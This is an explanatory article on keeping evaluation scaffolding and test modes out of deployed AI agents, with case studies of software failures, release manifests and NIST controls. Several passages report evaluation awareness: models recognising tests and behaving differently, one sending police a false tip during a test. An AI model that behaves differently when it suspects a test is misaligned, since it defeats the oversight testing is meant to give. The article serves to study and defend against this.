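# Keeping evaluation scaffolding and test modes out of deployed AI agents

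## What separates a test agent from a deployed one

An AI agent is a language model together with the program, tools and permissions that let it act over many steps. Besides explaining a shop's refund policy, as a chatbot can, an agent can look up the order, decide whether the customer qualifies and send the money back. The version of an agent that a company tests is almost never exactly the version it releases, because a test that paid out real refunds would be expensive and a test of hacking skill on strangers' computers would be a crime. Testers therefore replace some parts, switch others off and describe a made-up situation to the model. Somebody has to undo all of these changes before release.

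Sometimes developers remove only some of the test parts before deployment, or none of them, and customers end up with an agent that still contains them. Current models can also often tell a test from real work, and removing the test parts doesn't fix that. If a model behaves differently under test, its makers get results that don't apply to its work for customers.

### The parts of an agent, and why testers change them

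An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. By itself, the model has no memory between calls and can't run anything. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that it answers one prompt and stops. Testers often work with an unfinished version of the model because waiting for the final one would leave too little time to fix any problems they found, so their results describe a model slightly different from the one customers get.

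The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it. A test task needs a setting, and the system prompt is the natural place for one, so testers add a fictional company, a fictional customer, and a statement of what the agent can and can't access.

The harness is the program that sends the model prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Testers may cap the number of steps, record everything and run hundreds of copies at once. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the agent's own harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, logs the runs and grades them. Only the agent's harness should ship. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers it essential that the agent under test work roughly as the production agent does, and one of its own cases shows why. Claude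 Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed faulty grading and ambiguous tasks and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. The model itself stayed the same, but because several other things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the 53-point gain came from the harness.

Tools are the functions an agent uses to get information from other systems or act on them, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. Testers often replace these with mock tools, which return made-up results instead of performing the real action. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that an unreleased model with access to live systems might leak data or do damage during the test, causing the very harms the test is meant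 to forecast. They used a second language model to write a plausible reply to each tool call, but many mocks are a single line of code that returns the same answer every time.

A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of behaviour on or off without new code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes several ways to test a feature with a flag, such as switching it on only in a pre-production system, or in the live system only for the team's own staff, whom the software recognises by a special cookie. In either case, the code for both behaviours may be deployed to production together, and the flag determines which one runs. Testers of agents use flags to skip steps that need a person, since a supervisor can't approve each step across ten thousand trial runs. A test mode is a setting or group of settings that makes an agent run with test behaviour, such as mock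 tools or skipped approvals.

Credentials are the keys and passwords that give the agent access to other systems. The payments company Stripe issues separate test and live keys. With a test key, according to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, a refund request returns a simulated refund, no bank or card network moves any funds, and by default the customer gets no email. The key in the code determines whether a request is a test or live, regardless of which dashboard the developer has open.

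Safeguards are the filters, monitors and approval steps that stop an agent from doing harm. Testers may turn them off to find out the most a model could do, because they would learn little if a filter blocked the first request. Anthropic describes running cybersecurity evaluations without the released models' cyber safeguards as standard practice.

The last difference is the environment, meaning everything the agent can act on: files, networks, databases, websites and the people it reaches through them. Testers put the agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. They also wipe the sandbox between runs so that traces of one attempt can't affect the next. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tests because it had read the history of earlier attempts in the code repository. Larger organisations also keep a staging system,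 a rehearsal copy of production, which is the live system that real people use.

Isolation keeps a test agent's actions from reaching real people and systems. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Because the pages were real, the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while performing one of these tasks, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts.

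Even a purpose-built test environment can affect the live one. Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with live mode, so a developer who changes a setting in test mode may also change it for paying customers. Stripe now recommends its newer sandboxes, which have their own settings, for new work.

Evaluation scaffolding is everything that testers add to an agent or its surroundings only for testing, including mock tools, test flags, the made-up scenario and the evaluation harness. The term can be confusing because many engineers use "scaffold" for the agent's permanent prompt and tool descriptions, or for its harness. Hugging Face wrote its glossary partly because researchers at a 2026 conference couldn't agree on what the word meant. Unlike evaluation scaffolding, those permanent parts belong in the product.

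### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles 2,000 refunds a day. Its engineers keep two builds of the agent, which differ in three places.

| Part | Test build | Live build |
|---|---|---|
| The issue_refund tool | A mock that always returns "success" | Calls the payment company and moves money |
| Human approval | A flag skips it | An employee approves every refund over $100 |
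| System prompt | Includes the line "No real money moves" | Has no such line |

Each difference is sensible in the test build. Each would look quite different to a customer if it reached production.

Suppose a deployed agent still has a mock refund tool. A customer sends back a broken kettle, and the agent checks the order, calls issue_refund, gets "success" and writes that the money is on its way, though the tool has sent no money. The customer has no reason to worry yet, because refunds usually take some days to arrive. If the shop asks people to allow five days, 10,000 customers will have received the same false message before the first of them has grounds to complain. Meanwhile, the shop's figures would look excellent, because every refund call returns "success".

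Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent covers both the agent's actions (whether it verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation) and whether the records show the refund as processed. With the mock in production, the invented shop's agent could pass every check on its actions without issuing any refunds.

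If the team had tested with a Stripe test key instead of a mock that can only succeed, they would probably have found the same mistake within minutes. Stripe separates test objects from live ones, so a refund request that pairs a test key with a real payment should fail with an error.

The approval flag is harder to spot from outside. If it ships, most customers notice nothing, and those with large refunds notice only that the money comes faster. Someone who claims $900 for a laptop that never arrived back at the warehouse gets paid in seconds and is unlikely to report it. If one refund in twenty is over $100, 100 payments a day go out that an employee should have reviewed. The loss shows up in the accounts, perhaps weeks later.

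The prompt line's effect is unpredictable because it depends on the model. The agent might tell a customer that this is only a test and no money will move, and the customer would then find the money in their account. It might assume nothing is at stake and approve claims it would otherwise question, or send a refund again after a slow response. Or it might ignore the line and work normally for months.

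The three test settings also depend on one another. In the test build, skipping approval is harmless because the mock tool pays nobody, and the prompt line is true for the same reason. The mock tool is the most obvious of the three, so an engineer might swap in the real one just before release and miss the other two. The agent would then pay out real money with no approval step, while its prompt still said the money wasn't real.

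### Four ways to go wrong

The refund agent's troubles belong to a larger set. Four failures can separate what a test found from what customers get:

- A test part ships. The mock issue_refund tool goes live, and customers get a success message in place of their money.
- The agent works from a false description of its environment. In four 2026 incidents that Anthropic reviewed, the prompt ruled out internet access while a misconfiguration had left it open.
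- The model recognises a test and behaves differently. The refund agent turns down a doubtful claim from a "Jane Doe" with order number 12345, then pays an identical claim from a real shopper.
- The model takes real use for a test. A blog post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), describes Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro treating current news as a giant hypothetical, and in one case supposing that its user was testing it.

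A leftover mock tool and a false line in a prompt are configuration faults, so an engineer can find them without examining how the model interprets them. The engineer can compare the live agent's parts with a list of what should be there. If, according to the prompt, the agent has no internet access, the engineer can test that by trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox. Such a fault is present on every run until someone corrects it.

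No file records whether a model believes it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Whether the model then behaves differently is a separate question. There is now little doubt that models can have this ability. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, and 5.38% of those from real conversations. But this was a fresh copy of the model answering a direct question about a finished transcript, which is quite different from a model coming to suspect a test unprompted in the middle of a job.

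Reading a model's written reasoning helps, up to a point. Anthropic first explained the 2026 incidents by saying that its models had believed they were in a simulation, an idea their reasoning kept returning to. It later withdrew that explanation as too strong because it had relied on the models' own account of their beliefs. Testers can observe only what a model writes and does, and "belief" is shorthand for that. The writing may not even be consistent within a single run. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) put several models into simulated environments and found many transcripts in which the model treated internet services as real in one place and as simulated in another.

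The same study distinguishes a model's suspicion that its surroundings are fake from its suspicion that someone is checking its conduct. The two are easy to confuse, but they can bias a test result in opposite directions. If the refund agent concludes that the money is fake, it may approve anything, and the test will make it look more careless than it would be in the live shop. If it concludes that someone is grading its honesty, it may examine every claim with great care, and the test will make it look safer than it is. A tester who knows only that the model suspected something can't tell which way to correct the score.

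Configuration and belief affect each other. Leaving the line "No real money moves" in the live prompt is a configuration fault that could well lead the model to mistake real customers for test cases, and deleting the line removes that cause. But a model can make the same mistake with nothing wrong in its configuration. In the Gemini case, the model seems to have thought the news was invented because it was more recent than its training data. Its answers were still mostly reasonable, though it wasted a good deal of reasoning. But it was only answering questions as a chatbot, and an agent with a live payment key could do more harm by making the same mistake.

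## How test tools and disused code have caused software failures

The refund agent is an invented example, but companies that run ordinary software have made very similar mistakes. One stockbroker sent price quotes based on test data to a live market, and the internet company Cloudflare broke many of its customers' websites by switching off a test tool. Because no language model was involved, these failures are easier to trace, often to a few lines of code or one missed step. Several happened even though the company had taken a precaution that seemed sensible.

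### Knight Capital and the eighth server

In 2012, Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It used a router called SMARS, which received "parent" orders from Knight's other software and filled each one by sending "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. On the morning of 1 August, SMARS bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had asked for. The fullest public account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled with the commission without admitting or denying the findings.

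The trouble began with Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its live servers, where a flag could still start it. Power Peg depended on a counter that added up the shares already traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and didn't retest Power Peg. The function could no longer stop child orders when the parent was full, but nobody noticed because it wasn't in use.

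Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's old flag. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server without it.

From 27 July, Knight put the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so. The staged release, normally a good precaution, probably achieved very little here, because orders carrying the flag would arrive only when the exchange's programme opened on 1 August. Until then, the eighth server would have seemed to work as well as the other seven.

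Knight had one more chance to catch the mistake. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were full, but it had no way to send this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, an average of roughly 19,000 per order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and a short position of about $3.15 billion in other stocks, and it lost over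 $460 million.

Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, and orders with the flag were still arriving, so they began running Power Peg too, like the eighth. Going back to the previous version is usually a safe response to a bad release, but here it restored the version in which the flag activated Power Peg.

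The SEC listed several checks that could have prevented or limited the loss. A second technician could have spotted the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed that limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

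Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have been simpler than any of these. The missed server might still have mishandled the new orders, but it could not have run the broken function. The engineering rule is to delete retired code from every server and confirm it is gone before reusing its flag.

### Was Power Peg a test program?

In some accounts, the Knight case is even closer to that of the refund agent, because the code that lost the money was leftover evaluation scaffolding. Dolfing (2019) writes that Power Peg "was a test program", built to push share prices up and down so that Knight could check its other trading algorithms in a controlled environment.

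The SEC describes Power Peg as a discontinued function that had filled parent orders and stopped at the right number of shares, and never calls it a test program. That sounds more like a tool for real orders than one for moving prices in a laboratory. The test-program story may go back to August 2012, when Nanex, a market data firm, guessed from the pattern of trades that Knight had accidentally released its testing software into the live market. Durden, the pseudonymous writer of the financial blog ZeroHedge, reprinted the theory before the SEC gave a different explanation. Dolfing may have had another source for the test-program claim, but on the SEC's evidence Power Peg was old production code.

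Ten months earlier, in October 2011, Knight had an accident that did involve test material. It used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and when trading began on Monday morning, one of its desks was still generating automated quotes from that data. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. This accident is much closer to the mock refund tool than Power Peg is, because the software worked properly but its data was made up.

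Knight responded by limiting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. The SEC thought this too narrow because it guarded only against the same accident in the same system. Knight had not asked whether its other systems could send out wrong orders for other reasons, as SMARS did the following August.

### Cloudflare and the test tool nobody needed

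Knight's losses are a good reason to remove things that production doesn't need, but Cloudflare had an outage on 5 December 2025 because it tried to do so in a hurry.

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, and its web application firewall inspects incoming requests and blocks attacks. That week, researchers had disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. To protect customers who used React, Cloudflare began gradually releasing a change that let the firewall hold up to 1 MB of each request in memory for inspection, instead of 128 KB (Cloudflare, 2025). During the release, its engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules before customers got them couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customer traffic, so the engineers turned it off.

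They made this second change through a different system, which sends settings to every server in Cloudflare's network within seconds.

Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The test tool relied on a rule whose action was "execute", which ran another set of rules, in this case the ones under test. To turn the tool off, the engineers used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a faulty rule. They followed Cloudflare's standard procedure for the killswitch, which the company had used in earlier incidents but never on an "execute" rule. The servers skipped the test rules as intended, but later code still tried to read a record of their results. There was no record, so the code failed and the visitor got an error page.

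The outage began at 08:47 UTC and lasted about 25 minutes. It affected customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and used a particular set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. The bug had been in the code for many years.

The engineers were right that the tool did not affect customers while it was running. They had much less reason to be confident that switching it off was safe, because doing so made the servers run a combination of code that had never run before. They carefully released the change that obviously affected customers, but sent out the one that seemed harmless to all servers at once. If they had released both gradually, the first few servers would probably have started returning errors while the rest kept working, as long as those few included some with the older software.

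Removing a test part changes production, so engineers should release the removal as gradually as a new feature. Cloudflare had already begun work on gradual releases after a similar, longer outage on 18 November, but hadn't finished. By May 2026, it had completed the work that it said would have prevented both outages. But Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage in February to an attempt, under the same safety programme, to replace a risky manual process with an automated one.

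### Google Cloud, with a flag and without one

Two Google Cloud systems failed within a month of each other in 2025. The first failed in May, after a configuration change turned off a flag that should have stayed on. Google said a new feature caused the June outage, partly because the feature had no flag.

The May failure involved virtual machines (VMs), which are simulated computers that customers rent. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), the flag controlled how one component reported the state of these machines to others. With the flag off, Spot VMs, which Google can shut down when it needs the capacity, got stuck while shutting down. The backlog of stuck machines grew until it slowed work on other types of VM too. At the worst point, operations such as creating a machine typically took minutes instead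 of seconds, and the slowest took hours. Google has safety checks to make this kind of change go out gradually, but they didn't trigger, and the change spread quickly. The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

Google published its full report on 27 May and said it had paused further flag rollouts for the affected system. Two days later it added a feature to a different system, Service Control, without a flag. That feature caused a much more visible outage, though nothing suggests that the pause was related to the missing flag.

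Service Control checks that each request to Google's services is authorized and within the customer's quota. Ventrata, a customer whose checkout stopped working when Service Control failed, reprinted Google's report on the outage in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). According to the report, Google released new Service Control code region by region, as it should, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. On 12 June, somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and in every region Service Control's servers read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

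Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The code included an emergency switch, called a "red button", for turning off the new check, and the engineers had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but one of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because all its servers restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on.

Google's new check was available in every region from the start. It had a red button, but that only let engineers turn the check off after something had gone wrong. With a feature flag, the check would have started switched off, and Google would have turned it on for its own internal projects before any customer's.

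Google's conclusion that a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging seems too confident. The crash required the new check to be on and a policy with blank fields to arrive, so staging would have revealed the fault only if someone had tried such a policy there. If Google had finished turning the flag on for everyone before 12 June, the blank fields would still have crashed every region. Proper error handling, which Google admitted was also missing, would have prevented the crash with or without a flag.

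In June, Google released the code gradually, but the new behaviour reached every region at once. Knight had done much the same with its servers in 2012. In both cases, the staged release showed only that the new code did no harm while it wasn't running. Engineers should release the behaviour gradually too, switching it on for a small group first and giving it the sort of data it will later process, including data with errors.

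### Do flags prevent failures or cause them?

After the June outage, Google promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. Readers of its May report might have doubted that more flags were the answer. A flag had activated Power Peg, and Cloudflare's killswitch, a flag for emergencies, had triggered the December outage.

The case for flags is that software will sooner or later do something its makers didn't expect, and flipping a switch is much faster than writing, testing and releasing new code. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), from the reliability engineering blog Surfing Complexity, strongly favors killswitches for this reason. It also warns that every reliability feature adds complexity and can therefore create failures that nobody foresaw. Each independent on-off flag doubles the number of possible settings, so a program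 with ten has 1,024 combinations, and no team is likely to test them all.

Both arguments are correct, and which one applies depends mostly on how a company manages each flag. Every flag should have an owner, a test for both settings and a removal date.

Knight's flag seems to have had no removal date, no owner and no full test. With a removal date, somebody would have had to deal with Power Peg in 2003 or soon after. An owner might have objected when colleagues wanted to reuse the flag. A test on all eight servers, disconnected from the market, would have revealed the fault on the eighth before the exchange's programme opened.

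Cloudflare is a harder case. A killswitch is meant to be permanent, so regular rehearsals would be more useful than a removal date. Cloudflare had used its killswitch several times before and could fairly have said that it had tried both positions, but it had never run its servers with this particular test tool off. A test of both settings has to cover what the switch controls as well as the switch itself.

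It's difficult to say whether testing with the flag off or giving the flag an owner would have prevented Google's May incident. Testing might have revealed the stuck machines, but the harm came from a backlog that built up over time, and a short test could have missed it. Google doesn't explain how the change came to disable the flag, so it's unclear whether an owner would have noticed. The change did so much damage partly because it spread too fast, which depends on how a company releases changes to its flags.

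The rule that decides who gets a flagged feature also needs testing, because even a well-maintained flag can turn the feature on for the wrong users. Appfarm's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes such a case. Appfarm provides software for building applications and promises customers that they decide when changes move beyond their development environments. In May 2026, it was introducing a large new feature behind a flag that was supposed to check which version of Appfarm's software an environment was running. The flag mistakenly checked the customer's current development version, which updates automatically every week, so the feature turned on in environments whose owners hadn't chosen to update them.

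Flags can still be useful. Knight had no quick way to turn off Power Peg and kept trading for 45 minutes, while Google's red button ended most of a worldwide outage in about the same time. But a flag that nobody maintains is itself disused code, and it may be safer to delete it along with whatever it controls.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Most of an agent is ordinary software, and it fails in the same ways as other software. On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI products. OpenAI (2026) reported that its engineers undid the update within an hour, but a bug in the deployment system kept them from properly blocking it. An automated process then reinstalled the update, and the products failed again. Similarly, an automatic release could restore a mock tool that engineers had removed from a live agent.

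Differences between a test build and a live build can also hide a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse for some users in March and April 2026, though the underlying model service was unaffected. One change was meant to save time by clearing the agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn, so the agent continued working without the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the fault, partly because of an experiment that ran only inside the company. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic has since said that more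 of its staff will use exactly the version customers get.

An update can bring back old instructions as well as old code. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published offensive posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said an update had accidentally restored deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The failure resembles Power Peg's, except that Power Peg ran only when an order arrived with the right flag, while an old instruction can affect any reply a model gives. Disused tools pose a similar risk. Ordinary code runs only if other code calls it, but a model may call a retired mock tool if it is still on the agent's tool list.

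Faults in an agent can also be harder to notice. Error pages are easy to count, so Cloudflare's automated alerts led it to declare an incident three minutes after the trouble began. Claude Code gave worse answers, and at first Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. On 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. It later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

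Making checks "fail open", a popular repair for web services, could be dangerous in an agent. When such a check breaks, requests go through without it. Cloudflare and Google both promised to make more of their checks work this way after their outages. This is sensible for a quota check, since letting a few customers exceed their limits is better than a worldwide outage. But if the refund agent's approval step failed open, every claim over $100 would go through without an employee seeing it. The alternative is to block requests until the check works again, which can also disrupt service. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models, and Google Cloud (2026) reported that customers had increased error rates for almost two hours. Blocking requests is still probably the better choice for an agent that can move money.

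The comparison with ordinary software is weakest when it comes to testing itself. Nanex guessed that Knight had accidentally released its testing software, and said it traded recklessly because it "doesn't think it's dealing with real dollars". For ordinary code, that is only a figure of speech. Code can treat a test differently from real use only if a programmer has written instructions to do so, and another programmer can find those instructions by reading the code. A language model can detect signs of a test, such as a customer called Jane Doe or a suspiciously tidy database, without anyone having written such an instruction.

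All the engineering rules above depend on software behaving the same way in production as in testing when the code, settings and inputs are the same. For example, Cloudflare's engineers could reproduce the old code's failure in a laboratory by using the killswitch with an "execute" rule. Engineers can't count on the same consistency from an agent whose model can distinguish a test from real use.

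## Listing and comparing the tested and shipped configurations

A second technician could have found the server Knight Capital missed by comparing it with the other seven. A team releasing an agent similarly needs to compare the version it tested with the version customers will get. The comparison has to include text as well as code, because one sentence in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new program can.

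A release manifest lists the exact model, prompts, tools, flags, permissions and safeguards that make up one version of an agent. The team makes one manifest for the agent it tested and another for the agent it plans to ship, compares them line by line, and decides what to do about every difference before release.

### Writing the two manifests

A script should generate both manifests from the running agents, because an engineer who writes one from memory will record what the team meant to build. For example, a flag may be off by default but on in one region because a colleague switched it on there months ago. The script should record the value the agent is using.

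Many harnesses assemble the system prompt from templates when a conversation begins, so the manifest should contain the final text sent to the model. The script can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even a comma in the text does. Details that vary between conversations, such as the date and the customer's name, need to be replaced with placeholders before hashing, or the hashes will differ even when the prompts are otherwise identical.

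The manifest should list the model's exact version, because a provider can put a new version behind an old name. It should also list settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before answering. If an agent hands part of its work to a second model, that model should have its own line. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Reddit users complained that Claude Code gave tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs.

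Each tool needs a line for the description the model reads and another for the code that runs when the model calls it. The refund agent's two builds could have identical descriptions of issue_refund even if one build calls a mock and the other moves money. For credentials, the manifest should record whether a key is for testing or live use and what it permits, but never the key itself.

### Sorting the differences

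A comparison program can list every line that differs between the two manifests, including lines that appear in only one. The team then has to sort the differences into required, harmless and forbidden. For example, a test payment key in one build and a live key in the other is a required difference. The team should have evidence that a difference is harmless before accepting it. The rest are forbidden, and the team has to remove them and repeat any tests they affected. Any unsorted difference should block the release.

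For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

| Manifest line | Tested agent | Shipped agent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 2 March | 16 March | Forbidden: repeat the tests on the later version |
| Reasoning effort | High | Medium | Harmless if the agent does equally well on the same tasks at both settings |
| System prompt | Includes "No real money moves" | Has no such line | Forbidden: delete the line and repeat the tests |
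| Description of issue_refund | "Refunds an order" | "Refunds an order after a return" | Forbidden: test with the shipped wording |
| Code behind issue_refund | Mock | Calls the payment company | Required |
| Payment key | Test | Live | Required |
| Customer records | Made up | Real | Required |
| Approval over $100 | Skipped | An employee approves | Harmless if a smaller batch with simulated approvals leads to the same decisions |
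| Limit on steps | 30 | None | Harmless if no test run reached 30 steps |

The model reads the prompt line, so the test scores are for an agent with a prompt that no customer's agent will have. The line therefore shouldn't count as a required difference, even though it is true in the test and would be false in the shop. The tool description is a smaller case of the same problem.

The team should write down the required differences before it compares the two manifests, because a leftover test part can make them match where they should differ. If the live build still has the mock issue_refund tool, that line is identical in both manifests and the comparison program won't list it. The team therefore has to check that every required difference is present. It also needs a few rules that apply to the shipped manifest alone. For example, "approval skipped" should block the release regardless of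 the test build's setting.

Each required difference leaves part of the live agent untested, in this case the code that pays customers. The team could shrink this gap by running the real refund code with a test key from the payment company, so that only the key differs on the payment side.

It can take very little work to show that a difference is harmless. If the longest test run took 19 steps, the 30-step limit had no effect on those runs. A change in reasoning effort takes more work to check because it can affect every answer slightly, so the team has to run many tasks at both settings.

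### What NIST's guidance covers

The idea of separate test and live configurations is much older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security controls. Control CM-2(6) requires a baseline configuration for development and test environments that is "managed separately from the operational baseline configuration". A baseline configuration is a specification that an organisation has formally reviewed and agreed on, so the two baselines serve much the same purpose as the two manifests.

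NIST explains that separate baselines protect live systems from accidents during testing and let an organisation keep its live configuration stable while testers change theirs freely. It says the test configuration should mirror the live one "to the extent practicable", so that test results are representative. NIST (2025) revised the catalogue to improve the security of software updates but did not change the wording of CM-2(6).

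Two configurations under separate management can easily drift apart, and CM-2(6) doesn't require anyone to compare them. Another control, CM-8(6), comes closer by requiring an organisation's inventory to include the configurations it assessed and any approved deviations in the ones it deployed. But FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, includes neither control in its required baselines, according to its *Configuration Management (CM)*. FedRAMP does require providers to document and approve any deviations from their established settings.

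NIST had ordinary computer systems in mind. Its examples of what belongs in a baseline include system components, operating procedures, network layout and security controls, and it suggests using automated tools to track operating system and application versions. It doesn't mention system prompts, tool descriptions or model versions, though organisations can add these because NIST lets them define their own configuration items. An organisation that used only NIST's examples could keep baselines for both its tested and shipped agents and still miss a difference in their prompts.

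NIST is developing overlays, which are versions of its controls for AI systems, and plans separate ones for single agents and groups of agents. The draft outline NIST (2026) released in January was for predictive AI, which doesn't have an agent's tools and standing instructions.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026 shows that a few configuration lines can cause a lot of trouble. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April. On 26 March, it released a change with a bug that kept clearing the agent's old reasoning, which it fixed on 10 April. On 16 April, it added a limit to the system prompt of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final response, which it reversed on 20 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked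 like a general, inconsistent decline.

A manifest would have recorded all three changes, but it wouldn't have shown that they were harmful. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible so that people could raise it themselves, but most stayed on the default, and Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

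At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems users were reporting. A staff-only experiment that changed how messages queued on the servers made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. Comparing the staff and public manifests would have revealed that experiment. An unrelated display change also hid the bug, but the comparison could have missed this change because it was in public builds too.

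The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, a condition that a manifest would not list because it depends on what the user does. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic decided to have more of its staff use the exact public build, which should catch faults that a staff-only setting hides. To catch this bug, though, someone would still have to leave a session idle for over an hour and notice that the agent had become forgetful.

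Only the broader tests revealed the 3% drop from the length limit. The drop appeared in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had added the limit to make the newer model less wordy. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to apply changes meant for one model only to that model. A product that offers several models therefore needs a separate manifest for each.

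Prompt changes also affect what published scores mean. InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older one. It also cites a Reddit user who said the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. If Anthropic published a manifest with each release, users could settle such disputes by looking up the prompt.

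### The Llama 4 Maverick leaderboard entry

A company can also advertise a score from one version of a model and release another. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version".

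The experimental version ranked second. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap in rank may exaggerate the gap in quality, because the score differences between models were often marginal. In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

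In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model it entered was customised to appeal to human voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules at the time didn't specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the entry's name, but readers still had no notice that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

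Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality people saw on services that were still adjusting their Llama 4 setups. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

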